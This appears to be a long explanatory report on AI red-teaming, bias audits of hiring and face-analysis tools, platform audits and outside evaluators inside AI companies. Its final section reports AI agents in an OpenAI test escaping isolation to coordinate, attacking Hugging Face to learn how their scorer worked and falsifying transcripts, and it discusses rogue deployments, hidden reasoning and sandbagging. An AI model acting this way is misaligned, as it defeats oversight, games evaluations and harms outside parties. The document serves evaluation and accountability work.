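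The research group FAR.AI also tested ChatGPT Agent. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's red team plan* reports that the group found only three partial vulnerabilities in 40 hours but criticised OpenAI's reliance on monitoring the agent as it worked, which could leave the system exposed if the monitoring failed.

| Exercise | Testers and time | What ended it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON, 2023 | 2,244 people, 50 minutes each | The event closed | Judges accepted 2,702 of 6,384 submissions |
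| Anthropic's first bounty | 183 people, over 3,000 hours | Two months passed | No universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic's public demonstration, 2025 | 339 people, about 3,700 hours | One week passed | Four people passed all levels, one with a universal jailbreak |
| CAISI on ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | Not published | Not published | Two vulnerabilities, and an attack that worked about half the time |
| UK AISI on OpenAI's biological safeguards, 2025 | May to August, hours not published | OpenAI calls the work ongoing | More than a dozen vulnerability reports |
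| FAR.AI on ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | 40 hours | Not published | Three partial vulnerabilities |

Most of the known limits on these exercises were dates, and none of the organisers announced that testing would continue until the testers ran out of ideas.

### Six marks of a real test

The problems in these exercises suggest six things to look for when a company says that it has red-teamed a system:

1. The company states the threat in advance, including who the attacker is and what counts as success. Otherwise judges end up arguing afterwards about whether a remark on doctors was a failure.
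2. Testers have the time and freedom to adapt. CAISI needed both to discover that two apparently harmless flaws were dangerous together.
3. They attack the system that customers use, with its filters, tools and account monitoring. Microsoft's outdated video component would not show up in a test of the model alone.
4. The company doesn't control the testers. It can't hand-pick friendly ones, keep them away from awkward subjects or stop them from reporting what they find. Outsiders who test without an invitation also need legal protection.
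5. Before testing starts, the company names a result that would delay, restrict or cancel the release. Without this, a company can find serious problems every time and still release every model, as happened in all six of the cases that Feffer and colleagues studied.
6. The company publishes the result, and testers attack the repaired system again. A fix that nobody has attacked is only another untested claim.

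There seems to be no study of whether systems tested this way have fewer incidents later, so the list is a judgement from a small number of cases. Some of the conditions also conflict. For example, publishing everything about a biological safeguard would help attackers, so the company might have to give the details to a government body and publish only the outcome.

| | DEF CON, 2023 | Anthropic's first bounty |
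|---|---|---|
| Threat stated in advance | Partly: 21 tasks, but no defined attacker | Yes: one method that answers all ten questions |
| Time and freedom to adapt | Very little | Yes, over two months |
| System that customers use | Unclear: some models had few safeguards | No, a prototype |
| Testers outside company control | Mostly, though companies helped design the tasks | Partly: outsiders, but Anthropic wrote the questions and judged the answers |
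| Result that would change a release | None announced | None announced: success earned a payment |
| Publication and retesting | Data without company names, and no reported retest | Yes, though Anthropic ran the retests and reported them |

The bounty was clearly the stronger exercise. Its biggest weakness is that no release decision depended on the results, though such a link would have been easy to add. Anthropic could have announced, for instance, that it would not release a model with these classifiers until a fresh group of testers had failed to repeat any universal jailbreak found in the previous round. DEF CON couldn't have met most of the conditions in a 50-minute session, and its organisers didn't need it to, so companies shouldn't cite their participation as evidence that their models are safe.

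### Who does the attacking, and whose harms they test

*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) compares red-teaming with content moderation, which means removing harmful posts from social media. Both rely on people who spend their days with disturbing material, and companies increasingly give this work to contractors, often overseas. Employees have more job security, but they may be unable to refuse an assignment, and confidentiality agreements can prevent them from raising concerns in public. Some outside experts receive free use of the model or professional prestige instead of money.

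Red-teamers also have to invent the harm themselves. Someone testing a chatbot for child safety may have to think like an abuser, and Gillespie and colleagues warn that acting against one's own morals can cause guilt and lasting distress. Little research looks at red-teamers specifically, so much of the concern rests on studies of moderators, some of whom developed post-traumatic stress disorder. Organisers have offered warnings, breaks and the right to refuse a topic. Gillespie and colleagues criticise organisers who concluded that an event was safe because nobody had visited the therapists on call, since people don't always use the help they are offered.

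Working conditions can affect the results too. Testers should be able to refuse a distressing topic, but the organisers then have to check that someone else covers it. Otherwise the worst material could get the least testing, and the report would show few failures there.

A team's background limits what it notices. Social media companies that began by asking their own employees to judge content often underestimated the harms to women and minorities, and AI companies could repeat that mistake. Teams can also miss differences between languages. At DEF CON, a German-speaking participant found that models stated false information with more confidence in German than in English, but the task on such differences drew only 414 of the 17,469 conversations. Microsoft's team tested a family of small models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch and found that safety training in English carried over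 surprisingly well, though the team said that languages with less available text needed further study.

The University of Tokyo's *Event Report* (2024) says that most red-teaming had focused on the West, a gap that Singapore's government held an exercise to address in late 2024. According to Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025), more than 350 people from nine countries tested four models for bias in English and regional languages. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) treats public participation as a way to centre testing on communities' own concerns. Gillespie and colleagues caution that asking people to describe their own mistreatment so that a company can improve its product can become exploitative. Paying them properly and letting them choose some of the questions would help.

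### Can red-teaming ever show that a system is safe?

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra observed that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. The same is true of red-teaming, because a failed attack does not establish a bound on the failure rate.

Red-teaming can help a regulator check a company's own safety claims without proving that the system is perfect, because finding one flaw is often enough to refute a claim. If a company claims that its safeguard stops people from getting help with a biological weapon, one repeatable attack shows that the claim is false. The company then has to fix the safeguard or make a weaker claim.

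Unsuccessful attacks can also show how much effort a protection adds, if there is a comparison. If testers break an unprotected model in ten minutes but fail to break the protected one in 500 hours, the protection has made the attack take far longer for people with their skills and access. Organisers could check those skills by including a system with a known weakness, as in an auditing game. If the testers miss that weakness too, their failure to break the real system is little evidence that it is secure.

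An estimate of the effort needed to break a safeguard applies only to attackers who resemble the testers, and only until someone finds an easier method. A safeguard that withstands 500 hours of attack may be enough against a curious teenager but not against a government laboratory. A company that reports that testers found no way past its safeguards should therefore say who the testers were, how long they tried and what access they had, so that readers can compare them with the attackers who worry them.

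## Audits of hiring tools, platforms and other systems in use

Auditors also test AI products that are already on sale, sometimes without the company's permission and sometimes because a law requires an audit. These two kinds of audit have produced very different results. An uninvited auditor chooses which company to test and what to measure, whereas New York City's law on hiring software leaves much of that to the employer.

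### Naming companies in public

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether a face is male or female, sold to software developers by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++). About 80% or more of the people in two existing sets of test photographs had lighter skin, so Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. A dermatologist made the final decision on how to classify their skin types.

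The programs were right about 88% to 94% of the time overall, but darker-skinned women, who made up 21% of the portraits, accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors. IBM's program misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women and 0.3% of lighter-skinned men. Poor photographs don't fully explain the gap, because it also appeared among the South African portraits, which were of consistent quality.

The companies received the results in December 2017, and the public learned their names in February 2018. That August, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and added two companies (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019).

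| Company | Named in the first study | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Errors on darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Errors on all faces, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

All three named companies released new versions, IBM after 66 days and the other two after about 190. IBM and Microsoft mentioned the study when they announced their updates, so it probably influenced those updates. Naming several competitors at once may have helped, because none would want to be the only one that hadn't fixed the problem.

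The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence. Nobody had tested their programs in 2017, so those programs may have improved too. The two companies also weren't chosen at random. Amazon was selling its software to police forces, and the head of Kairos had responded publicly to the first study. Still, both companies had six months to read about the problem, and their programs were about as bad on darker-skinned women as the named companies' programs had been a year earlier. Publicity seems to have been much more effective with the companies it named than with others.

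The second audit was useful because IBM's figure alone would have made the problem seem nearly solved. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on a copy of the benchmark, but it counted only the answers in which its program was more than 99% confident. Raji and Buolamwini measured an error rate of 16.97%.

Publicity also pushes companies to fix what the auditor measured, which may not be what matters most. Police use face recognition mainly to identify people, not to guess their sex. When the US standards agency NIST tested 189 programs in 2019 on whether two photographs showed the same person, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the program. The fixes can also cause harm, as when IBM built a more diverse collection of faces from Flickr photographs without the consent of the people in them.

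Public criticism worked here under favourable conditions. Any developer could buy access to the programs, the results were easy to understand, and the companies could improve their products within months. Vendors of hiring software are harder to shame in this way. An outsider usually can't see an employer's applicants or the scores they received, and applicants can't switch to a fairer program.

### New York City's audit law

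New York City's Local Law 144 is meant to solve the access problem by making employers publish the figures themselves. The city council passed it in 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023. It covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. They may use the tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool before using it.

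The software's maker may arrange the audit, but the employer is still responsible for making sure one is done. An auditor doesn't count as independent if she helped build or operate the tool, or has a financial interest in the employer or the maker. But either company can still choose and pay the auditor, the same arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat.

The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios. Suppose a tool advances 300 of 1,000 men (30%) and 180 of 800 women (22.5%) to an interview. The women's impact ratio is their selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group, or 22.5/30 = 0.75. The auditor does the same for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. The law doesn't require her to examine age or disability.

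US employment regulators use a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no such limit. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) points out that the law does not require employers to act on disparities found in their audits. The employer in the example could publish its ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool, although a rejected woman might use the figure in a discrimination claim under other laws.

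### What an impact ratio misses

For tools that score candidates rather than accept or reject them, the city's rules require the auditor to compare the share of each group that scores above the median for all candidates. This can hide a serious disparity if the employer uses a different cut-off. Suppose 100 women score between 45 and 55, half of them above 50, while 50 men score about 20 and another 50 score about 80. The median is 50 and half of each group scores above it, so the impact ratio is 1, which indicates no disparity. But an employer who interviews only candidates scoring above 70 would interview 50 men and no women.

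Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, looked for the problem in real data while the rules were still in draft. A recruitment company gave them scores for 77,460 candidates from ten models. They checked each model for bias by sex and by ethnicity, making 20 comparisons, each with both the median and the company's actual cut-off. In three comparisons, the ratio for at least one group was below 0.8 at the company's cut-off but not at the median. Filippi and colleagues work for Holistic AI, which sells audits, but the arithmetic is easy to check. They suggest averaging the ratio over all possible cut-offs, though when an employer has a fixed cut-off, the simplest remedy is to use that one.

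Even a ratio calculated at the right cut-off doesn't show why the groups differ. Gaebler and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rate 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in Texas on a scale from 1 to 5. When only a 5 counted as a success, Black and Hispanic applicants did better than white applicants. When 4s also counted, white applicants did better, and when 3s counted too, the groups were almost equal. The estimates were imprecise, and either bias or differences in qualifications could explain the gaps.

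They separated the two explanations with a correspondence experiment, in which applications differ only in details that suggest race or sex. They made eight versions of each application by changing the name, pronouns and similar clues, and had eight language models rate them. The models generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones. Because the qualifications were the same, the clues to race and sex must have affected the ratings.

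This is a better test of unequal treatment than the impact ratio, but a tool that deletes names and pronouns before scoring would pass even if it marked people down for something closely associated with their race, such as a language they speak. Other researchers have found disparities in the opposite direction with different models and tasks, so a result for one hiring tool is weak evidence about another.

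Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), whose company Eticas.ai sells software for these audits, describe further gaps from an auditor's perspective in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. The law doesn't say where or when the data must have been collected. They suspect from the mix of people in some published audits that the data didn't come from New York. Cen and Alur add that a company may leave out data from particular periods as long as it discloses the choice. An audit of the software alone can't show whether managers later reject the women the software recommended.

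Galdon Clavell and González Sendino also object that the city's rules let auditors exclude any group under 2% of the data from the impact ratios. Native Americans, at about 0.2% of the city's population, will usually fall below that line. The objection is fair, but the rules still require the summary to give the group's size and selection rate. A ratio based on six people would be mostly noise, so publishing those figures instead seems a reasonable compromise.

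The greatest weakness may be that the auditor relies on data from the company she is auditing. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, who have carried out audits under the law, even prefer that the company run the tests and the auditor check the evidence. They concede that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping, but argue that checking is more efficient and that an auditor who ran the tests herself would lack the distance to judge them.

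Back-checks, as in Gujarat, would better address that last point. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino propose something similar for New York, where the regulator would choose a small share of audited systems and rerun them with the developers and auditors. That would test the data as well as the calculation.

### Why a missing audit proves so little

*Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18, or 4.6%, and the required notices to applicants from 13. Gaebler and colleagues cite a separate count of 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

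The counts are not enough to establish that most employers were breaking the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace a human decision. Under the city's rules, a tool does so if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether they use a tool in any of these ways.

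When an employer has published no audit of its hiring software, an outsider can't tell whether it has complied with the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". For example, an employer that automatically interviews the 50 applicants a program ranks highest has to publish an audit. A second employer might use the same program but publish nothing, because it says its recruiters consider the ranking alongside each applicant's experience and give it no special weight. A third might use no such software, and a fourth might be withholding an audit it plainly has to publish. A job applicant can't tell the last three apart from their websites.

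The same discretion means that the published audits probably make the tools look better than they are. Nearly all the impact ratios that Wright and colleagues found were above 0.8. An employer that gets a worse result can stop using the tool, or decide that its recruiters never relied on it much, before it publishes anything. The law would have succeeded in the first case and failed in the second, but readers of the public record can't tell which happened.

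Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners who worked with the law for *Auditing Work* (2024). They concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and software makers, and people in the field disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The interviews can't establish how common each problem was, but they help explain the low counts, because companies that think they are exempt have no reason to hire an auditor.

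The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department had relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Complaints are a poor guide to how many employers obey the law, because few applicants know that software rejected them, and fewer still would know to check for an audit. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about the tools to the city's helpline, three quarters of the calls didn't reach the right department.

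The Comptroller's auditors rechecked 32 companies in which the department had found only one case of non-compliance, and they found at least 17 potential cases. The cases are only potential because the auditors faced the same problem as the department in deciding who was covered. Still, a difference that large suggests that the department didn't check very thoroughly.

The city could fix part of this cheaply by requiring every large employer to declare whether it uses software to rank or screen applicants and, if it claims to be exempt, to explain why. Inspectors could then check the statement of any employer without an audit.

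### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

The European Union's law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act, avoids New York's coverage problem. The European Commission publicly designates the platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so everyone knows which services the audit requirement covers. Each service must pay for an independent audit at least once a year and publish the report.

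These audits cover far more than one ratio, including how a platform assesses the risks it creates, labels advertisements, explains its recommendations and handles user complaints. The platform has to give the auditor access to its data and premises. The platform selects the auditor, although the auditor can't have sold it related services in the previous year, can't audit it for more than ten years in a row, and can't accept a fee that depends on the result.

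Most of the work has gone to large accounting and consulting firms. For the first reports, published in late 2024, EY audited Google and Meta, KPMG audited TikTok, and FTI Consulting audited X. Holistic AI, which criticised New York's ratios, audited Wikipedia.

The auditors passed platforms on many duties but gave negative conclusions on others. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform that mislabels a few advertisements can get the same overall opinion as one that ignores half its duties. To see how well a platform did, readers have to go through the conclusions duty by duty. A platform that doesn't get a fully positive opinion has a month to report how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't.

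The negative conclusions are some evidence that these audits aren't a formality, since an auditor determined to please the platform would have avoided them. But the auditors may still have missed the most important failures. Many of the duties are vague, such as the duty to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks a platform creates. Auditors can't directly measure whether a platform has done this, so they need a benchmark, and the platform's own policies are the easiest one to find.

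Researchers had predicted some of these problems. Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt warned in *Taming the Few* (2021) that a handful of rich platforms could capture the auditors who depended on them for work. The legal scholar Daphne Keller argued in *The Rise of the Compliant Speech Platform* (2024) that platforms which expect an audit will prefer rules that are easy to standardise and count, even when judging a post well requires attention to its context. Her objection resembles Power's worry about auditors who check control systems, except that here the audit may also make the product worse.

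The Commission doesn't have to accept the auditors' conclusions. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million after its own investigation, partly because X had obstructed researchers who wanted to study its public data. Under New York's law, by contrast, fines start at no more than $500, and until recently almost nobody was looking for violations.

### Testing without permission

Uninvited auditors can lose their access or be sued. In 2021 Facebook closed the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with the help of volunteers. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 after the group published reports on hate speech on the platform. A judge dismissed the case in 2024 and wrote that it was about punishing the group for its speech. The group still had to defend itself for months, which a graduate student could hardly afford.

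US law has become somewhat less of a threat to auditors. Researchers wanted to test job websites for discrimination by creating fake profiles, which would break the sites' terms of service. In 2020 a federal court concluded that this wouldn't be a crime under the main US law against hacking. A website can still close the accounts or sue for breach of contract. Buolamwini and Gebru ran less risk because they used the face-analysis programs as any paying developer would.

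A company may suspend the account of someone testing its chatbot's safeguards halfway through the study, because her requests look just like those of a person who wants to cause harm. Existing legal protections also fit this work poorly. At the workshop that Stanford HAI reported on, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said that these protections cover tests of software security, and that laws should explicitly protect people who look for bias, discrimination or other harmful outputs.

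In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues propose two protections for people who test AI systems in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find. A company offering a legal safe harbour promises not to sue them for the testing, and one offering a technical safe harbour promises not to suspend their accounts for it. Because companies might grant access only to friendly researchers, Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities or other independent bodies decide who qualifies. They also want researchers to be able to appeal against a suspension.

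A safe harbour can't protect everyone who claims to be a researcher, because a criminal could make the same claim. Independent approval helps with this, but it takes time and may exclude journalists or ordinary users who find a problem by accident. For most products, a better rule would protect anyone who reports a flaw promptly and does no damage, and require prior approval only for tests that could reveal something dangerous, such as how to make a weapon.

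Nicholas Carlini told the same workshop that a flaw in a model may affect the developer and every company that builds on the model, and that nobody had settled who should be told first. Avijit Ghosh of the AI company Hugging Face presented a system for coordinated flaw disclosure, modelled on the one security researchers use for software. It includes a process for resolving disputes about whether something is a flaw. Software security has less need of such a process because people rarely disagree about whether a stolen password is a problem.

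*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) developed the idea further, proposing a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that cover more than security, and a coordination centre that would pass each report to all the companies it might concern. The centre would be especially useful for jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that works on one model often works on competitors' models.

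Most of these audits still depend on companies' voluntary cooperation. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for research on the trustworthiness of generative AI, reasoning that the main obstacle was companies' control over their own services, not copyright law. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that companies can adopt. Since October 2025 the EU's Digital Services Act has let approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms, but only to study certain risks. Neither the safe harbour nor the EU access rule gives a rejected job applicant or her lawyer a way to test the employer's software.

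### Asking the public what to check

An auditor with limited time must also choose which systems and uses to examine. New York's law covers hiring, but AI agents now make small decisions for people throughout the day. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) searched for bias across 17 areas of daily life, then asked the public which cases most deserved review.

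Alexander and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 play characters of different races, gender identities and political views, with 20 characters in each group. All the characters faced the same choice, such as whether to give a feverish child medicine or call a nurse. A case counted as biased if the groups' choices differed by more than chance would usually produce. They kept 506 biased cases from 804 combinations of an activity and a type of group.

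The researchers were looking for differences and could replace a scenario up to three times if it didn't produce one, so their result doesn't mean that AI agents are biased in 63% of everyday decisions. Four attempts at the usual 5% level would give a false alarm in up to about 19% of combinations, or 150 of the 804, even if no real differences existed. Most of the 506 differences are therefore probably real, though any one of them could be due to chance. An agent may also behave differently when it works for a real person instead of playing a character.

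Alexander and colleagues then showed pairs drawn from 306 of the cases to 500 American adults. Over 8,010 comparisons, the participants prioritized high-stakes decisions, situations that many people face, and cases where every member of a group had made the same choice. The size of the gap between groups mattered less to them. This finding is a useful correction to audits based on a ratio, because a 40-point gap in a trivial choice may do less harm than a 15-point gap in a medical one.

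Participants were less reliable when a result matched a stereotype they held. In one case, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when they met a stranger. One participant objected that this portrayed women as too fearful, while another thought it was realistic. An auditor can use a crowd like this to find problems she would have overlooked, but she shouldn't drop a case just because the crowd wasn't worried about it.

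## Case reports from outside evaluators inside AI companies

Buolamwini and Gebru could test face-analysis software because any developer could buy it. In July 2026, AI agents taking part in an internal OpenAI test hacked Hugging Face. Nobody could have investigated that break-in by buying a product, because OpenAI held the records of what the agents had done, and outsiders could read them only with its permission.

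An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company, with access to its internal systems and staff. The public evidence on embedded evaluators is a small set of reports about companies that agreed to a visit. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies whether the developers of advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them, wrote most of these reports.

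Outside testers started with much less access. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has supported independent tests of unreleased models since the launch of GPT-4. METR's staff, then part of the Alignment Research Center, were among the early testers. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* repeats their warning from that time that nobody could reliably judge the launched model's dangerous abilities until the testers had examined the final version and trained it further themselves.

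### Checking a company's own argument

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. Anthropic defined sabotage as a model acting on its own, against its developer's intentions, in a way that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. It then asked METR to look for flaws in the argument. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) therefore mostly checks Anthropic's reasoning and evidence, and includes few new tests.

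Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a critical review by one of its own teams, sample data from earlier safety tests, and the evidence behind an internal decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a danger threshold. METR sent a checklist of assumptions for the company to confirm, asked follow-up questions and interviewed key employees. One question was whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents it relied on. Anthropic answered the checklist, but METR could not publish the answers.

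METR agreed that the risk was very low. It was less convinced by Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought the model could in theory pursue bad goals without writing much down, and that Anthropic's tests might not detect this. It considered this unlikely, so the disagreement lowered its confidence only slightly.

Outside evaluators can contribute even without running a test. In another dispute, Anthropic argued that a scheming model would gain little by pretending to be weak, since the company would then use it less. METR replied that a model might hide its abilities while it waited for a better opportunity.

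An earlier draft of METR's review of Anthropic's report listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published review lists 9 and 3, partly because Anthropic had revised the report in the meantime to address some of the others. Publishing both counts was a good idea, because readers who saw only the final one might think the report had needed little correction.

METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's report with the full one. It found the redactions small, clearly marked and justified by the risk of misuse or by commercial secrecy. Only two mattered to METR's conclusions: an estimate of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4, and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. On those points readers have to trust METR's review, rather than Anthropic's word alone.

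METR depended on Anthropic for nearly all of its non-public evidence. If the company had told the same lie in its documents and its interviews, METR might not have noticed. METR's review is good evidence that Anthropic's argument followed from the facts the company supplied, but weaker evidence that those facts were true.

### One report on four companies

METR's next large project examined companies instead of single models. This matters because a developer may use a powerful model internally long before releasing it, and a check only at release would miss that period. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company let METR test its most capable internal models and read their unedited reasoning, and supplied non-public information about how it used and monitored AI in its own work.

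METR asked whether the companies' own agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that keeps running without human knowledge or permission. It judged that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but that they couldn't yet make it hard to shut down. It expected such deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months.

Under some earlier agreements, METR needed the company's approval before publishing an evaluation report. For this report, each company could still withhold non-public facts about itself, but none had the right to approve the report or veto its conclusions. This is a gain because, when publication requires approval, readers never learn about the reports that were rejected. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits after their comments.

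METR was unusually frank about what the pilot could not do:

- Any company could leave without a public announcement at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information.
- Companies could remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting removals.
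- METR left out some unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment".
- It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

The most serious of these limits is that a company can leave the exercise without readers knowing, so they can't tell whether four companies began it or five. The company with the most to hide would have the most reason to leave, so a series of such reports could make the industry look safer than it is, even if everything in them were true.

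METR says that its need for good relationships with the companies affected its judgement calls, and the weak claims it describes leaving out were unflattering ones. Omitting weak claims is normally good practice, but if equally weak claims in a company's favour stayed in, the report makes that company look better than the evidence justifies. METR stands by its conclusions, and it deserves credit for disclosing a bias that few auditors would admit to, though readers can't tell from the disclosure how large the bias was.

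### Six days at OpenAI

The Hugging Face investigation was a harder test, because OpenAI had something embarrassing to explain. In late July 2026, OpenAI let in three investigators: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how their test's automated scorer worked.

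The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. On their first two visits, they worked from about 285 transcripts (records of what an agent did and how it reasoned), which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and provided 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The investigators then sampled 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that they now had the vast majority of the relevant activity.

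The extra visits led them to expand and revise the report significantly. OpenAI deserves credit for the invitations, but the revisions also show the risk of short engagements, since a report written after two days would have relied on a smaller set of records that the company had chosen.

Before the work began, the investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, mainly about what the agents did and why. OpenAI also set the period to be examined, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded earlier incidents during training and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The investigators didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards, its internal inquiry or its planned fixes. They also didn't assess whether the attack was part of a wider pattern or how training had produced the behaviour. The report is therefore strong evidence about what happened over a few days in July, but it can't show whether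 OpenAI should have prevented the attack or whether another is likely.

OpenAI requested one of the seven questions, on whether the test's design had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The question was fair because many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake. But it was also the question most likely to produce an answer OpenAI would welcome, since a flawed test would explain part of what had gone wrong.

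The evidence had other weaknesses. The investigators couldn't question or test the main model involved because OpenAI had shut it down. OpenAI says it barred its own researchers from using the model too. There was so much to read that the investigators handed most of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Greenblatt later wrote, according to Mother Jones, that the results were often wrong or overconfident, or missed key details. The agents under investigation had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, and the investigators couldn't rule out further changes.

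OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public, except the general scope and terms of the engagement. The investigators' private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They stated that, apart from the redactions they had marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders after an incident had affected some drafting and redaction decisions.

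The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and would trace the misbehaviour to specific training runs and test whether the planned fixes would work. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* wanted OpenAI to give investigators the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States. The comparison is apt because an airline can't limit a crash investigation to days it chooses.

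### What Anthropic promised and what it gave

The Hugging Face attack made outside evaluators' access to AI companies a public issue. In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing external evaluators inside AI companies, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 12 September that his company would do the same and promised evaluators "employee-like access".

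CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report of 15 October, says that both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. It also cites a person familiar with the talks who said that Anthropic had recently become more open.

On the same day, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. The six still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic's employees may share other information with them as they would with a colleague who works on the same risks.

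Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories that it defined in advance. METR can publicly say whether it considers a redaction justified, so Anthropic risks a public complaint if it abuses its right to redact. These terms are better than those of the Hugging Face investigation, where OpenAI could remove anything non-public.

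METR has the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is setting up:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, subject to redactions that the evaluator can dispute | None named |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

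SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving the group more access and freedom to publish afterwards.

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists four conditions that Anthropic says an evaluator of frontier models must meet. The evaluator needs enough expertise to notice when a test has failed, for instance because the model only pretends to share its developer's aims. It also needs financial and operational independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish without prior restrictions. SecureBio's current arrangement fails the last condition because Anthropic has to approve what SecureBio publishes. Some secrecy about biological weapons is easy to defend, but Anthropic could redact dangerous details without keeping a veto over the whole review.

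Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but its evaluator has less independence and power. Bank examiners work for a public authority with legal powers, and a bank can't pick them. Anthropic chose METR, set the terms and entered the arrangement voluntarily.

Excluding model architecture may also matter more than it seems. A person familiar with earlier negotiations told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can be the same information an evaluator needs to assess a risk. For example, a model's design can affect how much of its reasoning appears in readable text, and an evaluator who isn't allowed to see the design has to judge that without it.

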